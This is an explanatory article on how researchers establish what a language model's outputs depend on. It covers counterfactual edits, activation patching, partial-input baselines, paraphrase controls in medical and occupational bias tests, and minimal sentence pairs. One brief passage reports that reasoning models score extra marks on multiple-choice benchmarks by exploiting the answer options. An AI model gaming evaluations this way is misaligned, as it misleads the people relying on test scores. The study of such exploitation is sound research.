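# How to Establish What a Language Model Relies On: Perturbation Tests, Attribution Analyses and Controlled Comparisons

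## What it means for a language model to rely on something

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. People use these models to answer questions, sort documents and write programs, and mostly judge them by the share of answers they get right. That share gives little information about how a model arrived at its answers. A correct answer may come from the content of the question, or from phrasing that happened to go with that answer in the training data. The score is the same in both cases as long as that phrasing still goes with the answer. Researchers have developed several kinds of test to tell these cases apart, all meant to establish what a given output depends on.

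Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trained a classifier to label reviews from the Internet Movie Database as positive or negative, with 95.9% accuracy on the test reviews. They then searched automatically for small edits that would reverse its labels. One review praised a film's acting, characters and humour and ended with the score "7/10". Changing the score to "4/10" while leaving all the praise in place changed the label from positive to negative, so the original label, though correct, had depended on the score.

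Ross and colleagues looked at 902 reviews in which the search had needed to change at most about one word in twenty. They counted which words the edits removed or inserted more often than the words' ordinary frequency would predict. Edits toward a negative label tended to remove "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10", while edits toward a positive label tended to remove "4/10". They conclude that the classifier may ignore the content of a review when a numerical score is present. Their caution is justified because they chose the reviews with the smallest edits to expose simple patterns, so the counts don't measure how often the classifier behaves this way on reviews in general.

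The score in a review is a *cue*, a feature of the input that a model could use to produce its output. It is also a *shortcut*, a cue that predicts the right answer in some data but fails where the accidental link between the two is broken, as when a reviewer quotes a critic's "3/10" to disagree with it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) similarly defines a shortcut as a learned decision rule that nobody expects to hold when the data shifts slightly. Ordinary test sets seldom contain that shift, since they usually come from the same source as the training data, so a model can be highly accurate on them while relying heavily on shortcuts. The survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reports that shortcuts have made models significantly worse at handling new or adversarial inputs.

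### How a language model computes an output

The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. A stack of layers then transforms these lists, with each layer computing new lists from those of the layer below and mixing in information from other positions in the text. The list at one layer and one position is an *activation*. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write the computation as a chain in which $a^{(0)}$ is the input, $f^{(l)}$ is the function that layer $l$ applies, and $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$ for each layer up to the last.

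The model uses the final activation to compute a score $z_v$, called a logit, for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities by the formula $p(v) = e^{z_v} / \sum_w e^{z_w}$. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a capable model gives most of the probability to "Paris". The program running the model picks the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The prompt doesn't mention Paris, so whatever connects the tower to the city must lie in the *weights*, the numbers inside the functions $f^{(l)}$. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed afterwards. Information in the weights is called *parametric knowledge*, as opposed to information in the prompt. The film classifier is a network of the same general type, but its last step yields probabilities for two labels.

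If a language model's weights are fixed, the same input always leads to the same probabilities. An experimenter can also stop the computation at any layer, overwrite an activation and then run the rest. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) therefore treats a network as a complete causal graph, whose connections fully account for how an input becomes an output. Doctors can't run an equivalent experiment, because they can't go back and observe the same patient without the drug.

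### Reliance as counterfactual dependence

An output *relies on* a factor if changing that factor, with the rest of the input held fixed, would change the output. Let $y(x)$ be the output for input $x$, and let $x_{F \leftarrow f'}$ be the same input with factor $F$ set to a new value $f'$. The output relies on $F$ if $y(x_{F \leftarrow f'}) \neq y(x)$.

Philosophers call this relation counterfactual dependence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives its best-known form, from David Lewis in 1973: an event *e* causally depends on a distinct event *c* when *e* would occur if *c* did and would not occur if *c* did not. When both events have happened, only the second condition needs checking. The review with a 7/10 got a positive label, and that label depended on the rating because the review would not have got it with a 4/10.

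Each part of the definition leaves something for the experimenter to decide. One choice is the new value. Replacing "7/10" with "8/10" would presumably leave the label unchanged, but that wouldn't show that the score has no effect, so a claim of reliance is always relative to some contrast. The experimenter also has to specify the output. If an edit lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.9 to 0.5, the model's top answer stays the same even though its probabilities have changed considerably. Lewis later allowed for chance by saying that *e* depends on *c* if, without *c*, the chance of *e* would have been much less than it actually was. Applying that condition requires choosing a threshold for "much less".

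When we change a review's score to test whether a classifier relies on it, the prose should stay fixed. A person who gave a film 4/10 would normally have written a harsher review, but Lewis excluded reasoning that runs back from the altered event to whatever would have caused it and then forward again to other effects. He was right to, at least for testing a classifier, because if the score and prose change together, we cannot tell which of them the label relied on. The drawback is that the edited input is odd, a rave review with a poor mark, and the training data may contain hardly any like it.

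A negative result is harder to interpret than a positive one. Suppose that a review contains both "9/10" and "a masterpiece", and that either would be enough for a positive label. Changing either one alone has no effect, so a researcher who tests one factor at a time will conclude that neither matters. Mueller argues that research on the insides of neural networks systematically misses such causes because its causal methods are mostly counterfactual tests. Lewis recognized a related problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with two assassins who aim at a dictator, one of whom holds fire only because the other shoots. The shot caused the death, yet the dictator would have died without it. Lewis concluded that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. A clear demonstration of reliance therefore supports a causal claim, but failing to find reliance is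 weak evidence against one until someone has changed the suspected factors together.

Dependence also does not always pass along a chain. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking, but the survival did not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have been safe without it. In the same way, an output may rely on an activation that depends on a word in the prompt, yet not rely on the word itself. Testing the two links separately therefore does not show whether the output relies on the word.

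### Correlation, unused information and sensitivity to wording

A language model's output can correlate with a feature that the model does not rely on. High scores and warm prose go together in film reviews, so a classifier that used only the prose would still produce labels that correlate with the scores. Distinguishing it from a classifier that used only the scores requires a review in which the score and the prose disagree, no matter how many reviews are available in which they agree.

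A model also doesn't necessarily use all the information inside it. The activations for "The Eiffel Tower is in" might encode the fact that the tower is made of iron, which is irrelevant to predicting the city. Researchers can often extract such facts with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on activations. But Joshi and colleagues stress that a successful probe shows only that the information is available to an outside observer.

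Sensitivity to wording is harder to tell apart from reliance on a specific feature, because both involve changing the input and seeing the output change. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, further trained OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on 21,606 examples of facts, such as a place and its country, using a different grammatical pattern for each subject area. The smallest instruction-tuned model, with one billion parameters, then completed 93% of the facts correctly in the training phrasing but only 53% in paraphrase. The drop shows that wording matters, but not which aspect of it, since a paraphrase changes vocabulary, grammar and length all at once.

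Shaib and colleagues therefore varied these aspects separately. When they kept the grammatical pattern but replaced key words with antonyms, which should destroy the meaning, the same model still scored 90%. When they kept the names but used the grammatical pattern of a different subject area, it scored 42%. The model's answers relied on the match between grammatical pattern and subject area, and hardly at all on the meaning of those key words.

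The paper's own example is more striking but somewhat less representative. A model answers "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?". The second question has the same sequence of parts of speech as the first but no meaning. The 42% is evidence that the word "Paris" does not fully explain the answer, because the names had not changed. The familiar pattern was not sufficient by itself either, since the specially trained models got only 13% to 24% of facts right when random words filled it. To separate a specific dependence from general fragility, researchers need a *null baseline*, which is how much the output changes after edits that should not matter.

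### Three families of methods

Perturbation tests check whether an output changes when an experimenter alters one thing in the input, activations or weights. Attribution analyses estimate how much each word, internal component or training example contributed to an output. Controlled comparisons check whether results differ between two sets of test items, or two models, that match in everything but the factor under study.

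Perturbation tests stay closest to the definition of reliance because they make the change it describes. Attribution methods often estimate what a change would do, and their estimates can conflict. Bastings and colleagues show the results of four common methods on one classifier and one sentence about a film. One method ranked the word "eastwood" most important, two ranked it least important, and the fourth ranked it in the middle.

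### Pearl's ladder, applied to a recalled fact

A method may measure a different quantity from the one its conclusion is about. Joshi and colleagues use the statistical term *estimand* for the exact quantity that would answer the question, if it could be computed. They sort estimands using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which he describes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). The bottom rung is association. For example, sales records are enough to establish that shoppers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The next rung is intervention, which concerns what happens when somebody changes something. The top rung is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a case that has already turned out some other way. Evidence from a higher rung can answer questions on a lower one, but not the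 other way around.

Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher who only measures associations runs the model on many prompts about landmarks, records an activation $h$ in layer 5 and finds that it predicts the city $y$ that the model names, that is, $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$. This shows that the city can be decoded from layer 5, but not that layer 5 computes the city or even that later layers use this information, because an earlier layer might influence both the activation and the answer by separate routes.

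To get interventional evidence, the researcher overwrites the activation, a method called *activation patching*. While the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt, the researcher replaces its activation at the word "Tower" with one from a run on "The Colosseum is in", and the later layers continue from there. The estimand is now $p(y \mid do(h := h'))$, where *do* marks a value that the experimenter has imposed. If answers shift toward "Rome" over a set of such prompts, the researcher may say that changing this activation changes the answers, on average, under the conditions tested. This evidence does not show that the activation is the only place where the model looks up the city, since other routes might have the same effect, or that the result holds for other kinds of prompts.

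In the chain of layers set out above, everything after layer 5 depends on layer 5 alone, so overwriting the whole layer is bound to produce the Colosseum answer. We can learn something from the test only if we overwrite just part of the layer.

A counterfactual claim is about one particular run only, for example that a prompt produced "Paris" but would have produced "Rome" had the activation been different. Joshi and colleagues, following Pearl, require three steps to establish such a claim. The researcher infers from the observed run whatever unrecorded circumstances explain it, sets the activation to its new value, and recomputes the output with those circumstances unchanged. In their view, activation patching performs only the second step, and most counterfactual claims about model internals are interventional claims stated in stronger language. In a pilot survey, they judged that roughly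 half of the published claims they examined could be read as stronger than their evidence.

Part of this is disputable. If a network is a complete causal graph, as Mueller describes it, and its output involves no random draw, then there are no unrecorded circumstances to infer, and rerunning the model with one token changed is the counterfactual. That seems correct for literal edits, such as changing "7" to "4". The stricter demand has more force when the factor is a concept, like the sentiment of a review or the location of a landmark. Claims about concepts are harder to establish because many different edits would count as changing the location, for example, and each changes other things too, so someone has to specify which of those should have stayed the same.

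### Relying on a fact and knowing it

To say that a model relies on a factor is to say that a stated change to that factor changes its output, whereas to say that it knows something is to make a claim about what it can do across many situations. For example, a model may rightly rely on the words "Eiffel Tower" to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" correctly, yet fail to answer a differently phrased question that requires the same fact.

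Conversely, the film classifier's reliance on the score does not prove that it was unable to recognise praise. Replacing "7/10" with "4/10" tests whether the classifier follows the score or the prose when they conflict, while deleting the score would test whether it can label the review from the prose alone. A classifier might follow the score in the first test and still label the review correctly in the second. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses deletion in its definition of shortcut reasoning, which covers cases where a model answers correctly with a hint in the prompt but incorrectly once the hint is removed. Even such a failure on a single question does not show that the model would have failed had the question been phrased differently.

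## Editing an input and measuring how the output changes

The most direct way to find out whether an output relies on part of a prompt is to edit that part and run the model again. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy et al., 2026) does this with medical cases, including a message from a 28-year-old woman whose arms sometimes hurt after she sneezes. To test whether a model's advice depends on her sex, an experimenter first chooses the contrast, female versus male, and then the words to express it. In this case, changing "28F" to "28M" is enough, and it alters one of 58 tokens. The experimenter runs both versions with the same instructions and settings, measures how much the outputs differ, and repeats this on many other cases.

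The last step is to get a null baseline, for example by changing the woman's "somewhat intense ache" to a "fairly intense ache" and measuring the difference in the same way. According to Yang and colleagues, researchers have typically skipped this step, and some of their conclusions do not hold when it is included.

### Four kinds of edit

Researchers delete text, paraphrase it, change its meaning, or add text unrelated to the task. Each kind of edit tests a different prediction.

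Deletion tests whether the output depends on a piece of text. If it does, and nothing else in the prompt provides the same information, deleting the text should change the output. Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, tried this on DistilBERT, a small language model they had trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Deleting the word that seemed most influential reversed the label in 17.57% of cases, compared with 12.10% for a word chosen at random, so much of the apparent dependence on particular words also appeared with random deletions. Some of the random deletions presumably removed important words too, since many of these reviews are only a sentence long.

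If a paraphrase changes the answer, the model is sensitive to wording, but it is hard to make sure that the paraphrase kept the original meaning. Chen and Besenk checked all their edits, including the deletions, with a second model that estimated whether each version of a sentence implied the other, and with a measure of how natural the new version was. After they discarded the edits that failed either check, the 17.57% fell to 1.71%. Most of the reversed labels had come from edits that damaged the sentence or changed its meaning, and a change in meaning often justifies a new label. Human annotators agreed that 94.7% of the edits that passed the implication check kept the original label. But the checks were lenient enough that one of the paper's sample edits, which turns "It provides a fresh perspective" into "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", meets both thresholds.

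A counterfactual edit changes one factor in the input, and whether the output should also change depends on the question. Swapping the patient's sex should not affect the advice about sneezing, but it should reverse the answer to "Is this patient male?" A model that changes its advice relies on the patient's sex when it shouldn't, and one that still calls the patient female fails to rely on it when it should. Shaib and colleagues saw the second kind of failure when they replaced key words with antonyms and models kept completing the facts.

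Researchers can add irrelevant text to an input, which leaves the original text intact and should not change the correct answer. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) did this with natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). They added phrases such as "and green is not red" to the hypotheses, because earlier models had tended to answer "contradiction" when the text contained a negation. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. Negation may not account for the whole drop, because GPT-4 scored only 67.4% on another version of the items, padded with repeated phrases such as "red is red", which contain no negation. The two kinds of padding differed in length and position, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good part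 of the drop came from the oddity of the text.

In *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025) made this type of comparison by adding irrelevant sentences, with or without numbers, to problems from GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics word problems. Adding one sentence without numbers lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, an open model specialised in mathematics, from 94.09% to 94.01%. Adding one with numbers lowered it to 84.46%. OpenAI's stronger o3 lost less than two percentage points.

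Sun and colleagues conclude that language models are extremely sensitive to numerical information. Their evidence does not quite isolate the effect of numbers, because the sentences with numbers came from other GSM8K problems, while those without were general factual statements written with GPT-4's help. Sentences that look like part of a mathematics problem might mislead a model whether or not they contain a number.

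### Removing the question

A more drastic deletion removes a part of the input that the task seems to require, to test whether a model can answer without it. Researchers call this a partial-input test, and it became common in work on natural language inference. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained classifiers on the hypotheses from ten datasets without showing them the premises. On six of the ten, the classifier significantly outperformed always guessing the most common label. On SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs from Stanford, it was right 69.00% of the time, compared with 34.28% for always guessing the most common label.

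This happens because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses fell into habits. They saw a premise and had to make up one hypothesis for each label. In an example from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), the premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks. The contradictory hypothesis contains the word "not", and the neutral one adds a purpose, to help provide for her family. A classifier can learn such habits without seeing any premises.

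In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) describe how to run a partial-input test: choose the part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to it, train a new model from scratch, and test that model. They also explain why a low score does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts. In one version of SNLI, they put a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that A with B meant entailment, A with F meant contradiction and A with D meant neutral. Neither code word alone revealed the label, so a partial-input test would not reveal the problem, but a model that saw both could label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

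Feng and colleagues found a milder case in the real data. Their hypothesis-only classifier scored 70.10% on SNLI, and adding just the last noun of each premise to its input raised this to 74.6%. With only the noun "camera" from the premise, it correctly rejected the hypothesis that a young boy was crying. The most similar training examples described children smiling at cameras.

A high score from a partial-input baseline shows that a model can do well on the dataset without the premise, but a model that has the premise may still use it. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) makes this distinction. To find out whether a model given the premise uses it, a researcher has to edit the premise and see whether the model's answers change.

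With large language models, researchers can leave the question out of the prompt instead of training a separate classifier. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that models shown only the options of multiple-choice questions did significantly better than the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases. The correct options may have a recognisable style, or the models may infer the question from the options. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that much longer reasoning did not significantly raise the options-only accuracy of GPT-5 Mini, Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

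*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) describes tests in which researchers removed the answer options from a question, or sometimes replaced the correct option with "none of the above". Across 27 models and 15 benchmarks, multiple-choice scores were a good proxy for performance in practical use as long as the models reasoned only before they saw the options. This suggests that models gain some of their extra marks on multiple-choice questions by reasoning about the options themselves.

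Sun and colleagues applied the partial-input idea to GSM8K by removing the final sentence of each problem, which usually states what to calculate. Thirteen models still gave the expected answer to 20–37% of the problems, with GPT-4o the highest at 36.61%. GSM8K is not multiple choice, so random guessing would have got almost none right. Sun and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised these problems or similar ones, partly because the reasoning in the correct responses was the same as for the complete problems.

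Many of the missing questions are easy to guess, so the models may not have memorised them. In one of the paper's problems, Scotland has 220 castles, 40% of them are ruins and half of the ruins are unmanned. Anyone who had to reply with a number would probably calculate the number of unmanned ruins, 44, which is the expected answer. We can't tell how far the models remembered the questions and how far they inferred them without a human score or results on new problems of the same type.

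### Measures of change

The flip rate is the share of test items whose answer changes after an edit. It is easy to interpret and works with any model that gives short answers, but it misses changes in probability that leave the answer the same. Yang and colleagues give the example of an edit that lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. The answer is still "yes", so the flip rate stays at zero, even though the probability of "no" has tripled.

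Measures that use the probabilities do register such a shift. One is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, $KL(P\|Q) = \sum_k P(k) \log_2 \frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$, where $P$ and $Q$ are the model's distributions over the possible answers before and after the edit, and $k$ runs over those answers. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. In the example, the divergence is $0.95 \log_2 \frac{0.95}{0.85} + 0.05 \log_2 \frac{0.05}{0.15}$, or about 0.073 bits. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. It also depends on which distribution comes first, and swapping $P$ and $Q$ in the example gives 0.101 bits.

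The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids both inconveniences by comparing each distribution with their average, $M = \frac{1}{2}(P + Q)$. The formula is $JSD(P\|Q) = \frac{1}{2} KL(P\|M) + \frac{1}{2} KL(Q\|M)$. In the example, $M$ gives "yes" a probability of 0.90, the two KL terms are about 0.024 and 0.018 bits, and the divergence is their mean, about 0.021 bits. The result is the same in either direction and always lies between 0 and 1 bit. A shift from 0.52 to 0.48 would count as a flip, but its Jensen-Shannon divergence is only about 0.001 bits.

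None of these measures gives the direction of a change, which a claim of bias usually needs. Yang and colleagues estimate direction with a signed regression coefficient. They measure changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability to that of the alternative. In their study of occupations, each biography $i$ has an indicator $d_i$, which is $+1$ if the edit changes the subject from a man to a woman and $-1$ for the reverse. The model is $\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the log-odds of "professor" and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of that change that the swap does not explain.

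Because every $d_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the least-squares estimate is $\hat\beta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i \Delta_i$. Suppose that changing the subject of one biography from a man to a woman lowers the log-odds by 0.4, and that changing the subject of another from a woman to a man raises them by 0.6. Then $\hat\beta = (-0.4 - 0.6)/2 = -0.5$. Random sensitivity to wording would raise some of these products and lower others, so its effect would mostly cancel out over many biographies.

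Probability-based measures are also much better at detecting small effects. In simulations where Yang and colleagues set the size of the effect, the Jensen-Shannon divergence reliably detected moderate effects, while the flip rate detected them hardly more often than the 5% false-alarm rate that the test allows. However, probability-based measures require the model's probabilities, which some companies do not release, and the probability of the next token has no clear meaning as a summary of a long written answer.

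### Compound treatments and the matched paraphrase

Several different edits would change the patient's sex, such as replacing "28F" with "28M" or adding "I'm a man", and each has its own side effects on vocabulary, grammar and token frequency. Yang and colleagues call such an edit a *compound treatment*, a term from causal inference, because it combines the factor with one particular way of expressing it. If different wordings of the same change lead to different outputs, the patient's sex has no single effect on the output.

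Researchers can deal with this by restricting the claim to one precisely specified wording, checking that the effect is stable across many wordings, or estimating an average over them. Yang and colleagues take an approach related to averaging, checking whether the targeted edit changes the output more than harmless rewording does.

Their main null edit is a paraphrase that changes the same share of tokens as the targeted edit. To measure that share, they count the token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original text into the edited one, and divide by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 then paraphrases the original to the same percentage. It receives the measured percentage after each attempt and has up to 50 attempts to come within half a percentage point of the target. If no attempt does, the researchers generally keep the closest one that does not exceed the target.

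A control paraphrase needs to change about as much text as the edit it is compared with, because larger paraphrases flip more answers. When Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B decided whether patients could manage their problem at home, its flip rate rose from 6% for paraphrases that changed 5% of the tokens to 14% for those that changed 60%. A heavy paraphrase used as the control could therefore hide the effect of a one-word swap. If the control changes only one word, flips caused by heavy rewording could be wrongly attributed to the new content.

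For each case, Yang and colleagues subtract the divergence after the paraphrase from the divergence after the targeted edit, then test whether the average difference is above zero. They estimate the uncertainty in flip rates by repeatedly resampling the cases. In one control, they swapped the patient's sex and asked whether the patient was male. Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer in 87% of cases, 84 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase. In a second control, they made the patient a year older, which should not affect the answer to that question. Four of their five measures showed no effect, and the effect on the fifth, KL divergence, was barely significant.

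### Medical questions with a baseline

In their first experiment, Yang and colleagues tested an eight-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on 919 clinical vignettes from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. They had filtered out vignettes in which the patient's sex was clinically relevant. Swapping the patient's sex changed the model's answer in 14.9% of cases, and matched paraphrases changed it in 14.1%. That is roughly 137 vignettes against 130, a difference that could easily be due to chance ($p = 0.27$). Without the paraphrases for comparison, a reader would probably have concluded from the 14.9% that the model was biased.

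A 70-billion-parameter version gave a less clear result, reported only in an appendix. It changed its answer in 7.4% of cases after swapping the patient's sex and in 6.0% after a paraphrase. Both this difference ($p = 0.038$) and the difference in Jensen-Shannon divergence were statistically significant. The larger model seemed to respond to the patient's sex, though a paraphrase alone changed about four-fifths as many answers.

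Yang and colleagues then redid part of MedPerturb, a 2025 study by Gourabathina and colleagues. It had concluded that changes of gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. The new analysis covered 100 patient cases, two Llama 3.1 models and three yes-or-no questions: whether the patient could manage at home, should visit a clinic, or needed resources such as lab tests. Each edit swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added expressions of uncertainty or added colourful language. For each model and question, Yang and colleagues compared each type of edit with the matched paraphrase on five measures of change, which made 120 tests.

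Only five of the 120 tests were significant after correcting for their number, and all five concerned colourful language in the smaller model. Counting 120 tests overstates the independent evidence, because the five measures all describe the same cases. Two of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect, and neither involved gender.

The result for style depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Yang and colleagues also tried a simpler null edit, adding "A family member came with me to the appointment" before every case. Compared with that baseline, both uncertain and colourful language had many significant effects. But the style edits often rewrote more than half of the text, so much of the difference may be due to the amount of editing. The gender edits had no significant effect against either baseline.

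As a weaker baseline, Yang and colleagues ran each unedited prompt ten times, sampling tokens at random, to measure how much the answers varied on their own. Fourteen of the 24 combinations exceeded this variation, including two gender swaps in the larger model, but 12 of the 14 were not significant against the paraphrase baseline. The researchers caution that the two comparisons also use different statistics, so the stricter baseline may not explain the whole discrepancy.

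They also replicated Q-Pain, a 2021 study in which Logé and colleagues found racial disparities in a language model's recommendations for pain treatment. The original model, GPT-2 Large, which was old and small by 2026, was given 50 cases, each with the patient's race and gender varied across eight groups, which gives 28 pairs of groups to compare. Five pairs differed significantly after correction, compared with seven in the original study, and three of the five involved higher refusal rates for Asian men. For four of the five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect.

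This is weaker evidence against racial bias than it may seem, because two effects can both be significant and still differ in size or direction, and the replication did not test the difference between them. Yang and colleagues ran a directional regression on the same cases and found no disadvantage for Black or Asian men relative to white men beyond the effect of paraphrasing, but neither pair was among the five that had differed in the replication. The replication gives reason to doubt that race explains the original disparities, but it does not show whether, for example, GPT-2 Large treated Asian men worse than Hispanic men.

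### A gender effect that exceeds the baseline

The same framework does confirm a bias in occupation classification. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from Bias in Bios, a dataset De-Arteaga and colleagues published in 2019, and asked two Qwen3 models to identify each person's profession. They expected that changing the person in a biography from a man to a woman would make the models less likely to answer "professor", because training texts associate men with higher-status professions. The regression coefficient was about $-0.52$ for the 8-billion-parameter model and $-0.49$ for the 32-billion-parameter model, and neither result is plausibly due to chance.

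A shift of $-0.5$ in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 0.61. If a model considered "professor" and "nurse" equally likely for a biography, this shift would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But the log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, so the models were nearly always far too confident for half a unit to change the answer. In the larger model, the gender swap raised the flip rate by only 0.7 percentage points more than a paraphrase did. On a smaller set of 1,724 biographies, the effect on the flip rate was no longer significant in the 8-billion-parameter model ($p = 0.093$), but the effect in the regression still was.

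The bias would hardly matter in a program that sorts obvious cases, but it might matter in one that ranks borderline candidates by probability.

### Objections to paraphrase as the null

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even small changes of wording in a clinical text can shift the emphasis or make a patient seem less reliable, and a good doctor might respond to that. If some paraphrases change the meaning in this way, the baseline is too high and the test will miss real effects. They therefore interpret a negative result as a failure to distinguish the targeted edit from rewording, not as proof that the factor has no effect. The MedPerturb analysis also used only 100 cases, so it could have missed a modest effect.

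Two edits can change the same number of tokens without being equally disruptive. Replacing "he" with "she" swaps one very common word for another and leaves the grammar intact, whereas a paraphrase that changes as many tokens may introduce a rarer word or alter a detail of the symptoms. Paraphrases also often fail to match long edits in size. When the targeted edit changed more than 20% of the tokens, only 43 of 196 paraphrases came within the tolerance, and the other 153 changed too little. This makes a positive result easier to obtain, so it doesn't weaken the negative findings on gender, but it is a reason for some caution about the effect of colourful language.

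If a model gives different advice after "28F" becomes "28M" and nothing else changes, including any random draws, then its advice on that case relied on that token. This is true even if paraphrases change other answers just as often. Such a baseline result undermines the general claim that the model is especially sensitive to gender, but that may be little comfort to a patient who receives different advice because of a single letter.

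The most serious objection is that two edits can change outputs by the same amount and still have different effects. DiscrimEval, a test that Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023, presents decisions about people whose age, race and gender vary. Yang and colleagues ran 70 of its scenarios on Llama 3.1 70B and found that describing the person as Black rather than white raised the log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00. None of the 14 demographic contrasts they tried differed significantly from a matched paraphrase, but those tests compared only the amount of change. The researchers left out the directional regression that had exposed the bias about professors and nurses because it did not fit this design as directly. A paraphrase that raises the log-odds in some scenarios and lowers them in others can produce as much change as a demographic edit that mostly raises them, but only the demographic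 edit would systematically favour one group. One way to separate the two would be to express the same demographic contrast in several wordings and check whether the answers shift in the same direction each time.

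## Comparing performance on matched sets of test items

Editing one prompt can show that one answer depends on one part of the input. To find out whether a factor affects a model's accuracy in general, researchers build a matched set, in which every test item has a partner that differs only in that factor. They then compare the model's scores on the two halves of the set.

To make a matched pair, researchers usually start from an ordinary test item, mark the parts that carry the factor being tested, list what has to stay the same, and replace the marked parts with new content. To test familiarity, for instance, they might replace a famous company with an invented one while keeping the sentences, the question and the steps needed to answer it. Some items will be harder than others, but each new item should be about as hard as its original, so these differences cancel when the researchers subtract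 one score from the other.

If two sets of test items are not matched, they may differ in difficulty. Suppose that a model answers 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones correctly, whether the topic is familiar or invented. If 30% of the questions about familiar topics are hard, it will score 84.5% on them. If half of the questions about invented topics are hard, it will score 77.5% on those. The seven-point gap is due entirely to difficulty, but it could be mistaken for an effect of familiarity. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) raises this objection to CofCA, a 2024 benchmark on which models did worse with fictitious passages than with factual ones. The two halves of the benchmark contained different passages and questions, so unequal difficulty could account for the whole gap.

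### Minimal pairs of sentences

The smallest matched items are minimal pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ in one or a few words, and only one of the sentences is acceptable. BLiMP, a benchmark that Warstadt and colleagues published in 2020, contains such pairs for many points of English grammar. One of its tasks contrasts "Katherine can't help herself" with "Katherine can't help himself". Another contrasts "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" with "Amanda was respected by some picture". A model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

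A model that reads from left to right computes the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. The first three words of the Katherine sentences are the same, so their contributions cancel. Leaving aside the final full stop, the difference between the two sentences is

$$\log p(\text{herself} \mid \text{Katherine can't help}) - \log p(\text{himself} \mid \text{Katherine can't help}).$$

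The preference must therefore come from the last word, but the model might favour "herself" after "can't help" regardless of the name. A second pair about Robert would reveal this, because the same preference would lead the model to choose the unacceptable sentence.

### Which words account for a preference

Locating the source of a preference is harder when both sentences appear in one prompt. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that label one sentence of a pair as grammatical and the other as ungrammatical, then swapped the two sentences so that both labels were wrong. They tested four open models with three to seven billion parameters. A model was counted as right if it predicted the correctly labelled prompt better than the swapped one. They also asked whether this preference came from the *pivotal* words, "herself" and "himself",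 or from something else in the prompt.

These comparisons use perplexity, which for a single token is the inverse of its probability, $1/p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$. A token with a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a perplexity of 100. For a whole text, perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability. This averaging can hide an important error. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that a model can make a confident mistake on an input while its log-perplexity for that input is arbitrarily close to zero.

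Prins and colleagues therefore compared the prompts token by token. Suppose the perplexity of "herself" changes by 10 between the two prompts, that of "himself" by 6, and those of all other tokens by 4 in total. The pivotal words account for $(10+6)/20 = 80\%$ of the change. They call this share the plain proportion.

A second measure, the normalized proportion, accounts for direction. It averages the shares of the pivotal tokens and subtracts the median share of all tokens. In the example, the two shares are 0.5 and 0.3, so the result is about 0.4 if both changes favour the correct prompt and the median share is close to zero.

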